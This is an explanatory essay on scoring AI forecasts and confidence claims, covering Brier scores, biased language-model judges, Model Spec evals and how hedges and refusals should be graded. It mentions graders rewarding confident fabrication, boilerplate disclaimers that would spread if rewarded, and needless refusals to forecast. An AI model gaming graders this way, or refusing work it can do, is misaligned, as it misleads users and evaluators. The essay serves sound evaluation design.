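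Applying the method to forecasts requires separating uncertainty about the event from uncertainty about the estimate. "The ceasefire may well fail" describes the event, and a model could write it in all 20 attempts while unsure only about the future. "I'm fairly sure the chance is about 60%" describes the estimate, which the grader can check by running the forecast 20 times. The wording fits if the figures fall between 55% and 65%, but not if they range from 20% to 90%.

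### Judges that prefer confidence

Language models now grade many of the answers that other models write. The clearest evidence that these graders are biased against doubt comes from *Relying on the Unreliable* and *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, which found that reward models prefer confident wording. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that training a model to satisfy such preferences pushes it towards detailed fabrications.

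Kalai and colleagues point out that four of the ten benchmarks they reviewed use language models as graders, which may sometimes accept wrong answers as right. This weakens any penalty for errors. Suppose a scoring rule is set so that answering raises a model's expected score only when its confidence exceeds a threshold $t$. If the grader accepts a share $f$ of wrong answers, the threshold falls to $(t-f)/(1-f)$. With $f$ at 10%, a threshold of 75% falls to about 72%, and a threshold of 50% falls to about 44%. If the grader accepts confident wrong answers more often than hedged ones, sounding sure also raises the model's expected score.

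OpenAI uses an AI judge to measure how well its models follow the Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 test conversations covering 225 points in the document. GPT-5 Thinking scores each answer five times from 1 to 7, using the Model Spec and a short marking guide. An answer counts as compliant if its median score is 6 or 7. Compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking.

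The model that did the grading also received the top score, which may reflect real quality or a preference for its own style. The test also averages fewer than three conversations per point, so it provides little evidence about how models express uncertainty in particular. Guo and Wolfe themselves warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously.

They checked the marking guides by writing compliant and non-compliant answers and comparing the grader's verdicts with human labels. A similar check could detect a bias against hedging. For questions with known answers, the tester would write pairs of replies that differ only in how confident they sound, then see whether the grader's scores follow OpenAI's ranking. A grader fails if it scores a confident wrong answer above a hedged wrong one. The tester should judge the scores against the known answers, not human preferences, which can share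 the bias against hedging.

For forecasts, the simplest protection is to have the language model judge only extract the probability from the text, and have an ordinary program calculate the score by comparing that probability with the outcome.

### One forecast, two grades

Suppose a user asks in March whether a country will lift its ban on grain exports by 30 June. Governments have lifted about half of such bans within a similar period. The model's answer is "There is a 70% chance that it will. About 80% of my yes-or-no forecasts on trade-policy questions like this turn out right."

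Graders first score the 70% forecast. Its Brier score is 0.3², or 0.09, if the government lifts the ban and 0.7², or 0.49, if it doesn't. A forecast equal to the base rate of 50% would score 0.25 either way, so the model does better than the base rate by 0.16 in the first case and worse by 0.24 in the second. If 70% is the right probability, the model does better by 0.04 on average.

The second grade is for the model's claim that it gets 80% of trade-policy questions right, and the grader can give it immediately. Suppose the model has answered 60 such questions that have since resolved, and it got 39 right, or 65%. The claim is then 15 points too high. If the model's true success rate were 80% and the questions were independent, it would get 39 or fewer right less than 1% of the time. A claim of 70% would have been consistent with the record. Whether the government lifts this ban hardly affects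 the grade, since it adds only one result to the 60.

The grader has to decide in advance which questions count as similar. A narrow category like "grain-export bans" might contain only three past cases, while a broad one like "politics" would mix trade policy with elections, where the model may do much better. The grader should also record whether the model could see its past results, because if it could, the second grade mostly tests whether it reported them accurately rather than how well it can judge its own ability.

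A model shouldn't use a claim about its competence as a substitute for a better forecast. If events it gives a 70% chance in a subject happen only 60% of the time, it should lower those forecasts to 60% rather than keep them at 70% and add a warning that it tends to be overconfident. The competence claim should give the user information that the probability can't convey, such as how much the model usually improves on the base rate.

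Reporting the two grades separately is better than adding them together. A model that was right about half the time and always said so would get an excellent grade for judging its own accuracy, and a combined score could hide that its forecasts were of little use.

### Disclaimers, vague words and refusals

Here is how other answers to the question about the export ban should fare:

| Answer | Grade for the event probability | Grade for the competence claim |
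|---|---|---|
| "70%. About 65% of my calls on trade policy are right." | Score 70% on the outcome | Full credit, because it matches the record |
| "70%, but I'm an AI and can make mistakes." | Score 70% on the outcome | No credit |
| "The ban might be lifted." | Score as the base rate, 50% | No claim to grade |
| "I can't predict the future." | Score as the base rate, 50% | Wrong if the record beats the base rate |

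The disclaimer in the second answer is true, but it gets no credit because the model could attach it to any forecast. It therefore can't help a user tell a good forecast from a bad one. If graders rewarded it, the model would soon add it to every answer.

"Might" is compatible with a 5% chance and with a 95% chance. The grader should first ask for a number, because OpenAI tells its models not to volunteer percentages and the model may have been following that rule. If the model still gives no number, scoring its answer as the base rate is fair. A model with an unstated estimate of 70% then misses the average gain of 0.04 it would have received for stating it. This loss is larger when the model's estimate is a bigger improvement on the base rate.

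The same rule applies to refusals. If the model's Brier score on trade-policy questions is 0.21 and the base rate's is 0.25, refusing worsens the model's score by an average of 0.04 per question, and its claim to be unable to forecast is false. If its score is 0.28, refusing improves the score by 0.03, and the grader should credit the model for judging its limits well. The best answer in that case would give the base rate and explain that the model has no good reason to depart from it. This scores the same as a refusal and is more useful.

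### When a 70% forecast misses

Suppose an AI system forecasts a 70% chance that a ban will be lifted by 30 June, and the ban is still in force on that date. The forecast gets a poor Brier score of 0.49, but 70% may still have been right, because events with a 70% chance fail to happen three times in ten.

A miss should lower the grader's trust, though much less than a miss on a 5% forecast would. A grader who was 90% sure of the 70% figure, and thought the only alternative was 40%, should still be about 82% sure of it after a miss. A series of misses is much stronger evidence. If a model correctly gives each of ten independent events a 70% chance, four or fewer will happen only about 5% of the time.

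A grader can sometimes show that a single forecast was bad, but only from information the model could have had when it answered. For example, suppose a government announced in February that a ban would run until December. A model that gave a 70% chance in March that the ban would end sooner made a mistake, even if the government later changed its mind and lifted the ban.
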